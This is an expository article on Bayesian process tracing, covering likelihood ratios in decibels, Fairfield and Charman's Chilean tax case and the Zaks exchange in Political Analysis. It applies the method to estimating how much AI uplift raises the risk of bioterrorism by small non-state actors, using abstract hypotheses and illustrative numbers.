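# Bayesian process tracing for AI-enabled bioweapons risk: combining historical cases and uplift trials in one probability

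## Process tracing, Bayes' rule and the two kinds of evidence

Process tracing is a method from political science for explaining a single event. The researcher tests several rival explanations against detailed evidence of who knew what, who told whom, and in what order things happened. In the Bayesian version, the researcher also estimates how many times more probable each piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another.

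The method can be applied to the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) and biological weapons, which are organisms or toxins used to cause disease or death. Analysts want to know how much AI systems raise the probability that a small group without state backing carries out a biological attack. They cannot calculate this from past frequencies, because attempts have been few and AI help is new. There are two other kinds of evidence: histories of past weapons programmes and plots, which consist mostly of testimony and documents, and experiments on how much AI helps people without training, which mostly produce success rates. Bayes' rule can in principle combine both, because it applies to any proposition that has a probability, whatever the source of the evidence.

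### An example from Chilean tax politics

In 2005 Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the abolition of a tax subsidy that mainly benefited the rich, after resisting the measure for years. The political scientist Tasha Fairfield attributed the change to an "equity appeal". During that year's presidential campaign, the right's candidate blamed the governing centre-left coalition for inequality. The president responded by linking the subsidy to inequality and publicly challenging the opposition to help abolish it. The opposition feared that voters would punish it for refusing.

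Other explanations are possible. Chile's party system might encourage compromise, or the right's wealthy supporters might have stopped caring about the subsidy because by 2005 fewer of their assets qualified for it. In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) weighed Fairfield's evidence against these alternatives.

Informants in the governing coalition told Fairfield that the coalition had considered abolishing the subsidy in several earlier reforms and had dropped the idea every time because the right resisted. This would be very surprising if the party system produced the 2005 agreement, since the system had not changed and should have produced agreement earlier. Fairfield and Charman judged the testimony 1,000 times more probable under the equity appeal than under the party-system explanation. They judged it only about twice as probable under the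 equity appeal as under the explanation from shrinking assets, because the assets could have fallen past the critical point in 2005 as easily as in some other year.

The other item comes from interviews in which a finance ministry official and the former president told Fairfield that the right could not oppose the reform after its own candidate had complained about inequality. People in government would probably say this if it were true, but they might also say it if it were false, because the story flatters them. Fairfield and Charman trusted these informants enough to set the ratio at 10 against each rival.

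The same testimony can therefore be nearly conclusive against one rival hypothesis and almost worthless against another, so a claim that evidence is "strong" is incomplete unless it names the rival.

### Bayes' rule in odds and in decibels

The probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true is the *likelihood* of that hypothesis's evidence, or the likelihood for short. Dividing the likelihood under one hypothesis by the likelihood under a rival gives the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' rule then tells the researcher how to move from the *prior*, the probability before the evidence, to the *posterior*, the probability after it. The rule is simplest in odds, where odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75%:

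posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A reader who initially thinks the equity appeal and the shrinking assets are equally probable explanations starts at odds of 1 to 1. The first testimony multiplies the odds by 2 and the second by 10, which brings them to 20 to 1 in favor of the equity appeal. If these were the only two explanations, the equity appeal would have a probability of 20/21, or about 95%.

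The decibel scale turns this multiplication into addition. A likelihood ratio in decibels (dB) is ten times its base-10 logarithm. A ratio of 1, which favours neither side, is 0 dB. A ratio of 2 is about 3 dB, a ratio of 10 is 10 dB, and each further factor of ten adds another 10. Evidence for the rival has a negative sign. The same formula converts prior odds. The Chilean calculation, from even prior odds, looks like this:

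| | Equity appeal against party system | Equity appeal against shrinking assets |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 1 (0 dB) | 1 to 1 (0 dB) |
| Earlier attempts failed | × 1,000 (30 dB) | × 2 (3 dB) |
| Interviews with the official and the former president | × 10 (10 dB) | × 10 (10 dB) |
| Posterior odds | 10,000 to 1 (40 dB) | 20 to 1 (13 dB) |

With equal priors on all three explanations, the equity appeal still has a probability of about 95%, because the party-system explanation has almost none. A sceptic who favoured shrinking assets over the equity appeal by 10 to 1 would start at −10 dB, add the same 13 dB, and finish at 3 dB, or 2 to 1 for the equity appeal. The sceptic and the first reader agree about the evidence and differ only in their priors, which the calculation keeps separate from the evidence.

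Researchers can add decibels only if they judge each new item of evidence taking the earlier ones as known. Otherwise, when two accounts trace back to the same person, they will count that person's testimony twice.

Fairfield and Charman recommend the decibel scale partly because people perceive sound and light roughly logarithmically, so readers can learn to judge decibels of evidence somewhat as they judge loudness. They follow the statistician I. J. Good, who thought that one decibel, a move from even odds to about 5 to 4, was the smallest difference in belief that anyone can reliably report. A change from 75% to 90% is about 5 dB. They suggest roughly 30 dB for decisive evidence. They point out that a published example of "smoking gun" evidence is modest by that standard, with likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.05, a ratio of 4, or 6 dB.

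Priors matter a great deal when a hypothesis is improbable to begin with. Fairfield and Charman suggest a prior of −50 dB, or odds of 1 to 100,000, for a very implausible hypothesis. Decisive evidence of 30 dB raises this to −20 dB, a probability of about 1%. Evidence for a rare catastrophe can therefore multiply its probability by nearly a thousand and still leave it small.

### From analogy to explicit calculation

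Process tracers reasoned in roughly this way long before they used numbers. In the 1990s the political scientist Stephen Van Evera gave them names for different tests of an explanation. An explanation fails a hoop test if evidence that it requires is missing, and passes a smoking-gun test if the researcher finds evidence that would be very unlikely to exist if the explanation were false. Andrew Bennett's 2008 handbook chapter, *Process Tracing: A Bayesian Perspective*, compared this practice with Bayesian inference. Fairfield and Charman consider that chapter an informal analogy and date explicit attempts to apply Bayesian inference from about 2013. Bennett's own numerical treatment followed in 2015.

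In the same year, *Mixing Methods* (Humphreys and Jacobs 2015) presented a formal model for updating beliefs jointly from correlations across many cases and process evidence within individual cases, and applied it to the origins of electoral systems and the causes of civil war. The article's *Supplementary Materials* also translated the older tests into probabilities. In the early accounts, a hoop test assumes that the evidence has probability 1 if the hypothesis is true, and a smoking-gun test assumes that it has probability 0 if the hypothesis is false. Evidence about politics rarely justifies a 1 or a 0. Once the researcher allows values in between, the tests become regions on a continuous scale. Humphreys and Jacobs found surprisingly few substantive studies in which researchers reasoned openly about the likelihood of their evidence.

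Fairfield and Charman's 2017 article explained how to do so, and its appendix worked through the Chilean case in full, which they called the first exercise of its kind. They dropped Van Evera's categories, arguing that confirmation is always a matter of degree. Their 2022 book, *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference*, extended the guidance. In his review, *A Seminal Achievement*, Bennett (2022) credited them with showing that a researcher can in principle apply Bayesian logic openly to every piece of evidence in a case. He also highlighted that a researcher with many hypotheses need not compare every pair. The researcher can compare one hypothesis with each of the others and get the remaining ratios by division. In the Chilean table, for example, the first testimony favours shrinking assets over the party system by 30 − 3 = 27 dB, and nobody had to judge that comparison separately.

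Sherry Zaks criticised the method in 2021, arguing that a researcher's own sense of how strong the evidence is can easily inflate confidence in a favoured explanation. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2022) replied in *Understanding Bayesianism* that such doubts rested on a different understanding of the method. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026) address the same concern in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* by replacing judged strengths with a probability model of how many observations favour each side. The result is a *Bayes factor*, which is the likelihood ratio for a whole body of evidence, averaged over any unknown quantities in each hypothesis.

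### Case histories and uplift trials

Research on past biological weapons programmes and plots closely resembles Fairfield's work in Chile. Scholars have used interviews, court records and government files to reconstruct large state efforts, such as the Soviet Union's, and the failures of small groups, such as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. Aum attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent in 1995 after its biological efforts had failed. Many specialists conclude that access to information was rarely the main obstacle. People with scientific literature, money and sometimes relevant degrees still failed or lost years. In their view, these people lacked *hands-on skill* (called tacit knowledge in the literature), which comes from practice and supervision rather than text, or their organisations could not keep specialists working towards one goal for long enough.

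Uplift trials are experiments that measure *uplift*, the increase in a person's success at a task that is due to AI help, compared with other tools such as internet search. Researchers typically recruit people with little or no relevant training, randomly assign some to use an AI system and the rest to work without it, and compare how the two groups do. Some trials score written answers or plans, while others follow participants through practical laboratory work. Random assignment is the design's main strength because, if the groups are large enough, a difference between them is hard to explain except by the AI help. A historian studying a failed plot, by contrast, can always find several causes for the failure.

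Specialists who trust one kind of evidence often discount the other, and both sides have reasons. Someone who studies the historical cases will object that a trial participant works for a limited time on a task the researchers chose, in a setting someone else organised. The participant does not have to find colleagues, hide from the police or stay committed for years. If those difficulties are what stop real groups, a large uplift on the task is weak evidence about attacks. Someone who runs trials can answer that no group in the classic histories had an AI system to consult, so a skill that used to require a mentor may not require one now. They can add that the cases are few and that the surviving record depends on who was caught and who talked.

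Both objections have some merit, but they are hard to compare until they are stated as claims about likelihoods, which can be checked. Dismissing a piece of evidence means claiming that it would be about equally probable under either hypothesis, and so worth close to 0 dB. A historian who dismisses a trial has to explain why a high success rate would be just as likely if AI did not greatly raise the risk of attack as if it did. An experimenter who dismisses a case history has to explain why that history would be just as likely either way. They may then find that they differ by 3 dB, which hardly matters, or by 20 dB, in which case they know what to argue about. Fairfield and Charman think one of the more valuable uses of explicit numbers is to trace a dispute to different priors, different background assumptions or different readings of a particular observation.

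Even in a common unit, the two kinds of evidence cannot simply be added up, because case histories bear mostly on *which* obstacle stops small groups, and trials on how far AI lowers one of the obstacles. A large uplift in knowledge tasks should raise the probability of attack a good deal if a lack of explainable knowledge chiefly stops these groups, but much less if organisation stops them, because few were held back by knowledge. The case evidence therefore determines how much a trial result should count, which is the main reason for seeking one shared estimate instead of two separate ones. That estimate requires a model linking the two kinds of evidence. The work of Humphreys and Jacobs is the natural starting point, and their *Qualitative and Mixed Methods Inference* (2023) describes its later form.

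Fairfield and Charman warn that when the evidence points in different directions, small changes in the assigned numbers can shift the result from one hypothesis to another. Evidence on biological weapons is mixed in this way, so a single final figure deserves less trust than the range of figures that defensible inputs produce.

### The procedure, and how much of it anyone has done

An analyst who wants to carry the idea through has six things to do, in this order:

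1. **Hypotheses.** Define the event and the period, write down rival answers that exclude one another and cover the possibilities, and give each a prior probability.
2. **Likelihoods.** Take the case evidence item by item, judge how probable each item is under each hypothesis, and express the ratios in decibels.
3. **Corrections.** Reduce the weights where several accounts share a source or where researchers searched mainly for one kind of evidence, and repeat the sum with the weights that a critic would choose.
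4. **Trials.** Estimate uplift from the experiments, with its uncertainty, and allow for the differences between trial participants and the people of concern.
5. **Combination.** Join cases and trials in one model and derive a yearly probability of attack, with a *credible interval*: a range that holds the unknown quantity with a stated probability, given the model and the data.
6. **Review.** Ask people who disagree to assign the inputs independently, and compare the exercise with earlier uses of explicit likelihoods.

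No study published by October 2026 appears to carry out all six steps for biological weapons. Existing studies carry out some of the steps, mostly on other subjects. In the appendix on Chile, Fairfield and Charman compared four hypotheses on six observations and tested how much the answer depended on their priors and likelihood ratios, which covers the first two steps and some of the third. That appendix is longer than the article it re-analysed, which also discussed three other cases. Humphreys and Jacobs showed how to combine evidence within and across cases, but they applied their method to elections and civil wars.

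The labour involved probably explains much of the gap. Bennett, an enthusiast for the method, wrote that he would be surprised if anyone ever published a formal analysis of all the evidence from even one case. He expects most researchers to use Bayesian reasoning informally or to calculate weights for one or a few important pieces of evidence. The second approach looks like the practical one for biological weapons, where there are several cases and a set of trials to analyse. Researchers would assign explicit weights to the observations that best separate the hypotheses and cover the rest in ordinary narrative.

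## Stating the question, the rival hypotheses and the starting probabilities

Nobody can update an answer to "Is AI-enabled bioterrorism likely?" because updating needs a likelihood, and the proposition is too vague to give one. Two analysts who both put the chance of an attack at 1% a year could still answer differently. One might say no because she has next year in mind, while the other says yes because he is thinking of the next decade, over which the chance accumulates to nearly 10%.

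The analyst has to specify the actor, the outcome, the period and the comparison so that evidence can bear on the question. A state laboratory, a wealthy sect and a lone individual face different obstacles, and a single probability for all of them would hide those differences. The worked example covers small non-state actors, meaning individuals or groups with at most a few dozen people working on the weapon and no state backing. The outcome is a biological attack that kills at least ten people. Ten is arbitrary, but without some threshold an incident that makes a few people ill would count the same as a catastrophe. The period is the calendar year 2027. Fixing the year matters more here than in most risk estimates because the help AI systems can give changes so much from one year to the next.

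People most often leave out the comparison. If the probability of an attack is 1% with AI, it might have been 0.9% without AI or 0.1% without it. AI accounts for a tenth of the risk in one case and nine tenths in the other. The worked example compares 2027 as it will be with a 2027 in which the same actors have internet search and other older tools but no AI help. With these illustrative choices, the target question is:

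> What is the probability that at least one small non-state actor carries out a biological attack that kills at least ten people during 2027, and what would it be if these actors had no AI help?

### Why the hypotheses are about obstacles

Even when the question is stated precisely, historical cases and laboratory experiments provide almost no direct evidence about it. If a group tried to make a biological weapon in the 1990s and gave up, that history is about equally probable whether or not somebody carries out an attack in 2027, so as direct evidence it is worth close to 0 dB. The same is true of an experiment in which students do well or badly at a laboratory task.

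The absence of attacks is weak evidence when attacks are rare. Suppose the yearly probability of an attack is 1% if AI has greatly raised the risk and 0.1% if it has not. A year without an attack then has a probability of 99% in the first case and 99.9% in the second. Such a year provides only 0.04 dB of evidence that AI has not greatly raised the risk, so it would take more than 200 of them to reach 10 dB.

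Case histories and trials are much more informative about why attempts fail. Former members are more likely to say that they had the right literature but could not get the practical work to succeed if the main obstacle was hands-on skill than if it was knowledge. A trial bears on the same question, partly through its control group. If novices with only internet search do badly on written questions but follow practical instructions well, a lack of knowledge that can be put into words looks like the larger problem. Both kinds of evidence can therefore update one set of hypotheses about obstacles. Estimating a yearly rate requires a separate model of how often groups try and how often they succeed.

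The worked example has three hypotheses. Each says that removing one obstacle alone would raise small non-state actors' success more than removing either of the others:

- Under the knowledge hypothesis, the obstacle is what a good teacher could explain in words: what to do, in what order, and why an attempt went wrong.
- Under the skill hypothesis, it is hands-on skill.
- Under the organisation hypothesis, it is the difficulty of recruiting the right people, keeping them together and secret, and sustaining the intention for as long as the work takes.

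"Success" means the share of serious attempts that end in an attack as defined above. The ranking is for a world without AI help. AI might have changed which obstacle is largest, so without this condition a case from the 1990s and a trial from the 2020s would be evidence about different claims.

### How obstacles that act together become exclusive hypotheses

All three obstacles matter, but the hypotheses are still rivals because they are claims about which obstacle matters most. Suppose, as an illustration, that a group has a 50% chance of acquiring the knowledge, a 10% chance of then mastering the practical work, and a 20% chance of holding together throughout. Its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1%. Removing the knowledge obstacle would raise this to 2%, removing the organisational one to 5%, and removing the skill obstacle to 10%. The skill hypothesis is therefore true of this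 group, and the other two are false.

Hypotheses are *mutually exclusive* if no two can be true together, and *exhaustive* if at least one must be true. Barring exact ties, the three hypotheses are both, at least as a ranking of these three obstacles. Their probabilities therefore sum to one, so raising the probability of one hypothesis lowers the combined probability of the other two by the same amount.

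"Knowledge matters" and "skill matters" can both be true. Both could have a probability of 95%, and evidence for one need not count against the other. In the supplement to *Understanding Bayesianism*, Bennett, Charman and Fairfield point out that Bayes' rule still holds for overlapping hypotheses but becomes awkward. With three hypotheses, the analyst has to add up the terms for each one, subtract those for every overlapping pair and add back the term for the triple overlap, which takes seven likelihoods instead of three. Their more basic objection is that a claim of the form "X matters" is too vague for anyone to say how probable a piece of evidence would be if it were true.

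Their remedy is to treat each way the causes might combine as a separate hypothesis. In one of their examples, mass protest against dictatorships has two candidate causes: religious and nationalist leaders who are independent of the regime, and stolen elections. From these they build five mutually exclusive hypotheses. Either cause might be the central one; protest might require both; the leaders might be essential while a stolen election only strengthens their appeal; or the two might contribute independently.

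For biological weapons, the most important combination is probably knowledge with skill, because an AI system that explains a method can also help someone find out why the practical work failed. Change the illustrative chances to 40% for knowledge, 40% for skill and 20% for organisation. Removing organisation alone now helps more than removing either of the others alone, raising success from 3.2% to 16%. But removing knowledge and skill together raises it to 20%. An analyst who cares about this possibility cannot simply add a fourth hypothesis called "knowledge and skill together", since it would overlap with the organisation hypothesis. The organisation hypothesis has to split in two, one version in which organisation outweighs the other obstacles combined and one in which it does not, and the two versions have to share its prior. (The knowledge and skill hypotheses can stay whole, because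 removing both obstacles helps at least as much as removing the larger one.)

Bennett, Charman and Fairfield advise starting with simple hypotheses and adding complicated ones only if the evidence suggests they would explain much more. The worked example therefore keeps three hypotheses.

### Equal priors and informed priors

Each hypothesis starts with a prior of one third, following the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. Fairfield and Charman criticise authors who depart from this principle without explanation. Bennett, for example, discussed three explanations for why states have not used nuclear weapons since 1945: deterrence, the weapons' lack of military utility, and a moral taboo. He called them about equally plausible at first glance, which would imply a third each, but gave the taboo 40% and the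 other two 60% between them.

Equal priors are a convention, and an analyst with relevant knowledge may do better. Fairfield and Charman (2018), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research in Qualitative Social Science*, suggest asking how willing one would be to bet on one hypothesis over another before looking at the evidence. An analyst might argue that newcomers in ordinary laboratories struggle with delicate techniques even when they have every relevant paper, which favours skill over knowledge, and that clandestine groups of all kinds tend to quarrel and drift apart, which favours organisation over knowledge. If the analyst would bet on skill against knowledge at odds of up to 3 to 1, and on organisation against knowledge at up to 2 to 1, the illustrative informed prior is one sixth for knowledge, one half for skill and one third for organisation.

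This prior favours skill over knowledge by 4.8 dB and organisation over knowledge by 3 dB. A single piece of evidence as strong as the Chilean interviews, at 10 dB, would outweigh either preference. So the choice between the two priors matters mainly if the evidence turns out weak or contradictory.

The greater danger is using the same information twice. Many specialists favour skill or organisation because they have read the case histories. Suppose a specialist's prior already favours skill by 5 dB because of one famous failure. If the specialist then counts that failure as another 5 dB of evidence, the odds come out at 10 to 1 when they should be about 3 to 1.

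Fairfield and Charman show that this cannot happen in a correct calculation. Once a fact is part of the background information, learning it again adds nothing, because "X and X" is logically the same as "X". Its likelihood is then 1 under every hypothesis, so its weight is 0 dB. The theorem is sound, but a person can still make the mistake. It is safer to base an informed prior only on sources that will not reappear as evidence, such as studies of ordinary laboratory training. The worked example uses equal priors because they avoid most of the problem.

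### The exchange in *Political Analysis*

The rules about exclusive hypotheses and priors were central to a dispute in the journal *Political Analysis*. It began with Zaks (2020), *Updating Bayesian(s)*, which appeared online in May 2020 and in print in 2021. Besides raising the worry about inflated confidence, Zaks argued that the method's advocates gave researchers no consistent instructions and too little warning of what could go wrong. For example, greed and grievance could both lead people to join a rebellion, but she argued that advocates had not explained how to proceed when a hypothesis amounts to "this matters, too". She called for a halt to teaching the method until somebody had shown that social scientists could use it reliably.

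Bennett, Charman and Fairfield replied in *Understanding Bayesianism* that she had confused causes with hypotheses. Greed and grievance can coexist as motives, but only one of these four hypotheses about them can be correct: greed is the primary motive, grievance is the primary motive, the two contribute independently, or greedy leaders exploit their followers' grievances. They illustrated this with a murder that has two suspects, Adam and Bertrand, and three hypotheses: Adam did it alone, Bertrand did it alone, or Bertrand lured the victim to a place where Adam was waiting.

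They also attacked a rule Zaks had proposed in 2017 for theories that "work together". Under her rule, the probability that a clue is missing when both theories are true is the product of the probabilities that it is missing under each. Suppose one theory is a special case of the other, and the clue would be missing half the time under either. Her rule gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, for the two together. But both are true exactly when the narrower theory is true, so the probability should be 50%. The reply is conclusive on this point because it shows that the rule contradicts itself.

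In her rejoinder, Zaks (2022), in *Return to the Scene of the Crime*, accepted the distinction between causes and hypotheses and acknowledged that her own earlier work had overlooked it. She then tried the method on the murder. A witness saw Adam's car near the scene. Credit card receipts put Bertrand at a restaurant some way off at 7:45 that evening. And the victim's phone held a voicemail in which Bertrand asked for some paperwork to be dropped off near the scene by 7:30. Zaks gave the three hypotheses equal priors, as the letter had done, and tried to follow its reasoning in choosing likelihoods:

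| | Adam alone | Bertrand alone | Bertrand lured, Adam killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's car near the scene | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Bertrand's restaurant receipts | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| Bertrand's voicemail | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Posterior probability | 7.7% | 0.08% | 92.2% |

She was alarmed that the analysis put the probability of a conspiracy at 92%, although nothing connected Adam to Bertrand or either of them to the killing. Each number was cautious on its own, but together they had produced a confident conclusion from thin evidence.

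Her arithmetic is correct. In the table, the car and the receipts are equally probable whether Adam acted alone or with Bertrand, so they contribute 0 dB to that comparison. Only the voicemail favors a conspiracy over Adam alone, at 12 to 1, or about 11 dB, which is well short of the 30 dB that Fairfield and Charman call decisive.

The rest of the result comes from the equal priors. A conspiracy of a particular kind is a more elaborate story than a lone killer, and the letter's own supplement recommends giving elaborate hypotheses lower priors. If the conspiracy starts out one tenth as probable as each lone killer, an illustrative figure, the same likelihoods give it a posterior probability of 54% and Adam alone 45%. The defenders can fairly say that explicit numbers let a reader find this out in a minute. But Zaks had followed their published example, and nothing in it prevented this result.

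She also complained that the honest answer to "how probable is this evidence?" is often "it depends". Receipts from a distant restaurant are very surprising if Bertrand was the killer, unless he gave somebody his card to create an alibi. Probability theory does have a reply, which is to average over the possibilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a murderous Bertrand would arrange such an alibi one time in ten, and that the receipts would then have a probability of 0.9. Their overall likelihood under "Bertrand alone" is

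0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0945,

about nineteen times the value in the table. The probability that Bertrand acted alone rises from 0.08% to 1.6%. The conspiracy barely moves, but "almost certainly not Bertrand alone" has become a good deal less certain, because of a contingency that a hurried analyst would skip. So the theory can handle "it depends", though Zaks is right that in practice researchers may not think to ask.

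Zaks noted that the literature offers three methods for building compound hypotheses but no rule for choosing among them. Fairfield and Charman had conceded in 2017 that constructing exclusive hypotheses "is nontrivial and may require over-simplification". Their later book, *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference*, includes guidance on making rival hypotheses neither too simple nor too complex. How heavily to penalise a complicated hypothesis remains a judgement, as acknowledged in the supplement to the letter.

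Zaks's weakest point was her proposal to halt teaching. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield replied that nobody holds any other method to that standard, and that if a method requires training, people should be trained in it. Still, Fairfield and Charman's own experience supports some of her caution. They found that a day or two of intensive workshops was not enough, and that students' reasoning may get worse before it gets better. Zaks, who has published on process tracing and has training in Bayesian statistics, described herself as an ideal candidate for the method but had extreme difficulty with it.

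The defenders have the better argument on logic, but much of Zaks's criticism of the practice holds. Her central charge is that subjective numbers inflate confidence, and the murder example supports it. The 92% measures how the three hypotheses compare, given nine judgements and a prior, but it is easy to misread as a measure of how good the evidence is. Anyone who applies the method to biological weapons should expect the same misreading, from an audience with more at stake and less time to check the inputs. Varying the disputed weights numerically helps, but it cannot fix a badly chosen set of hypotheses.

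### Three ways to get the hypotheses wrong

The weight of evidence depends on the rival hypothesis, as it did in the Chilean case, so an analyst can make any favoured hypothesis look strong by comparing it with a weak one. In the biological weapons debate, the easiest weak rival to construct is a knowledge hypothesis under which anybody with the right instructions would succeed. Suppose that 90% of well-informed groups would succeed if this were true. A group with excellent literature would then have only a 10% chance of failing, compared with 98% under the skill hypothesis in the earlier illustration, where removing the knowledge obstacle raises success to just 2%. Its failure would therefore provide about 10 dB of evidence for skill. But the knowledge hypothesis in the worked example claims only that removing this obstacle helps *most*. It might raise success from 1% to 10%, in which case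 90% of well-informed groups would still fail, and a failure would provide only 0.4 dB. Because failure is normal under every serious hypothesis, the bare fact that a knowledgeable group failed is almost no evidence, though the details of how it failed may be much stronger evidence.

Another common mistake is to redefine a hypothesis after seeing the evidence. Suppose a group with trained biologists stalled on the practical work. A defender of the skill hypothesis may respond that the biologists had the wrong kind of training, since only experience with this very specialised work counts. That may be true, but it is a narrower hypothesis than the original and should get only part of the original prior. Suppose the narrow version would have received a tenth of that prior, and the stall has a probability of 0.8 under the narrow version and 0.02 under the other versions. The likelihood under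 the skill hypothesis as a whole is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 0.1. A defender who enters 0.8 overstates the likelihood about eightfold, or by 9 dB. Writing down in advance what counts as knowledge, skill and organisation makes this harder to do.

The last mistake is to leave out the correct hypothesis. The three hypotheses rank three obstacles, so one of them will come out as the most probable even if something else, such as controls on materials and equipment, stops most groups. Suppose, again for illustration, that the whole body of evidence has a likelihood of 0.01 under knowledge, 0.05 under skill and 0.04 under organisation. Equal priors then give posteriors of 10%, 50% and 40%. Suppose the hypotheses are then redefined to rank four obstacles, with access to materials as the fourth, and the evidence has a likelihood of 0.2 under the new hypothesis while the other likelihoods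 stay the same. With priors of one quarter each, the posteriors are 67% for access, 17% for skill, 13% for organisation and 3% for knowledge. The odds between skill and organisation are still 5 to 4, but skill is no longer the leading explanation and is now fairly improbable.

When a new hypothesis emerges during the analysis, Bennett, Charman and Fairfield advise returning to the original background information, setting priors for the enlarged set of hypotheses, and weighing all the old evidence again under the new one. Taking a little probability from each existing posterior would be wrong, because those posteriors already reflect evidence that nobody has yet assessed under the new hypothesis.

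## Assigning a likelihood ratio to a piece of case evidence

Suppose a small group tried to make a biological weapon and gave up. Years later, a former member tells an interviewer that the group had all the scientific papers it needed but could never get the practical work to succeed. The group and the interview are fictional, and the numbers for them below are illustrative. The statement seems to support the skill hypothesis, and Fairfield and Charman give a procedure for deciding how much. The analyst describes the observation precisely, assumes each hypothesis is true in turn, judges how many times more probable the observation is under one than under another, converts that ratio to decibels, and adds it to the total.

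### From a statement to a number

The description of the evidence should include its source, as in "a former member told an interviewer that the practical work never succeeded". The analyst knows only that somebody made this claim, and its truth may depend on which hypothesis is correct. In one of Fairfield and Charman's examples, a president's adviser says that Congress agreed to negotiate a pension reform because the president had appealed to the public. If the appeal persuaded Congress, the adviser is telling the truth and has little reason to lie. If the president's chief of staff bribed members of Congress, the adviser is mistaken or lying, and has an obvious motive to lie. Because the adviser's reliability depends on the hypothesis, it makes no sense to rate it once and discount the statement by the same amount under every hypothesis. Fairfield and Charman criticise a textbook by Derek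 Beach and Rasmus Pedersen for taking this approach.

The likelihoods also depend on how specifically the evidence is described. The probability that a particular person would say these exact words on a particular day is close to zero under any hypothesis about what stopped the group. In their appendix, Fairfield and Charman treat each piece of evidence as any statement with the same substance from the same kind of source. This doesn't change the ratio, because irrelevant details would lower every likelihood by the same factor. But a description as loose as "someone gave evidence for the skill hypothesis" is circular, because it already assumes which hypothesis the evidence supports.

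The analyst then supposes that each explanation in turn is true and asks how surprising the statement would be. If a lack of hands-on skill stopped the group, the statement is roughly what one would expect, although some members would refuse to talk or would blame a colleague. If a lack of knowledge stopped it, the member must be wrong that the group had everything it needed. This is plausible because people often don't know what knowledge they lack. If the group fell apart, the member may prefer to blame difficult science rather than quarrels. In all three cases, a member who fears prosecution has a reason to make the project sound hopeless.

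Fairfield and Charman found that they could judge moderate probabilities but had little intuition for very small ones. They therefore set the likelihood under the best-fitting hypothesis first, then judged how many times less probable the evidence would be under each rival. For the fictional interview, the likelihood might be 0.4 if skill stopped the group, a quarter of that (0.1) if knowledge did, and half of it (0.2) if organisation did. The ratios are 4 and 2, so the statement favours skill by 6 dB over knowledge and by 3 dB over organisation. Only the ratios affect these weights, so likelihoods of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.02 would give the same result.

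### When observations are linked

Now a second former member gives the same account. Adding another 6 dB would treat it as if the first interview had never happened. The correct rule for two observations E1 and E2 is

P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | E1, H),

where the vertical bar means "given". The probability of both observations under a hypothesis is the probability of one, times the probability of the other once the first is known. If skill stopped the group, a second account like the first is now quite likely. But two people who worked side by side would probably also share a mistaken belief that they had all the knowledge they needed, or share an excuse:

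| | Skill | Knowledge | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member's account | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Second member's account, given the first | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both accounts | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The second account adds only 1.5 dB, which brings the totals to 7.5 dB against knowledge and 4.5 dB against organisation.

Whether two observations are independent can depend on the hypothesis. Fairfield and Charman (2015), in *Formal Bayesian process tracing*, a longer early version of their article, illustrate this with a coin that comes up tails twice. If the hypothesis is that the coin gives tails 75% of the time, each tails has a likelihood of 0.75, regardless of the other toss. If the hypothesis is instead that the coin has a bias of unknown size and direction, the first tails makes a bias towards tails more probable, which raises the likelihood of a second. When every bias is equally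 probable at the start, the likelihood of tails rises from 1/2 on the first toss to 2/3 on the second. The first toss therefore favours the 75% hypothesis by 1.8 dB and the second by only 0.5 dB, although neither toss affects the other.

Whether two witnesses are independent depends on the hypothesis, so no standard discount for a second witness is adequate. The analyst has to estimate, under each hypothesis separately, how much the first account changes the probability of the second.

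### From one group to small groups in general

Fairfield and Charman wanted to explain one reform, whereas the three hypotheses in the worked example are about small non-state actors as a class. Any single group may be an exception, so proof that a lack of skill stopped one group does not prove the skill hypothesis.

Suppose, for illustration, that the obstacle that matters most in general is also the one that matters most in 60% of individual groups, while each of the others matters most in 20%. If skill is the main obstacle in general, the likelihood of the two accounts is an average over the three things that might have stopped this particular group:

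0.6 × 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.198

The same calculation gives 0.106 if knowledge is the main obstacle in general and 0.126 if organisation is. Skill's advantage over knowledge shrinks from 7.5 to 2.7 dB, and its advantage over organisation from 4.5 to 2 dB. With equal priors, the posterior probabilities become 46% for skill, 29% for organisation and 25% for knowledge.

The likelihood ratio for the general hypotheses also has a ceiling. If the record proved beyond doubt that skill stopped this group, the ratio would be 0.6/0.2 = 3, or 4.8 dB. At these shares, reaching 10 dB would take at least three such groups. If groups resemble one another more, so that the shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, the ceiling rises to 9 dB. The analyst should combine all the evidence about one group before converting it to a ratio for the general hypotheses. Converting each interview separately and adding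 the results could push the total past the ceiling, because it treats each interview as if it concerned a different group.

### The Chilean analysis in full

The appendix to Fairfield and Charman's article shows what a full set of judgements looks like. Besides the party-system and shrinking-assets explanations, it includes a third rival to the equity appeal: the right simply followed the material interests of the median voter, as parties competing for votes are supposed to do, and would have accepted the reform without the president's challenge. Fairfield and Charman weighed six observations. The table gives the decibels in favour of the equity appeal, calculated from their likelihoods:

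| Observation | Against party system | Against shrinking assets | Against median voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attempts at reform failed | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Official and former president credit the appeal | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Earlier talks with business failed | 26 | 30 | 26 |
| Adviser reports legislators' fear of losing votes | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Newspaper reports that the candidate's team saw a trap | 30 | 30 | 20 |
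| Deputy admits that the party gave way reluctantly | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Total | 156 | 133 | 115 |

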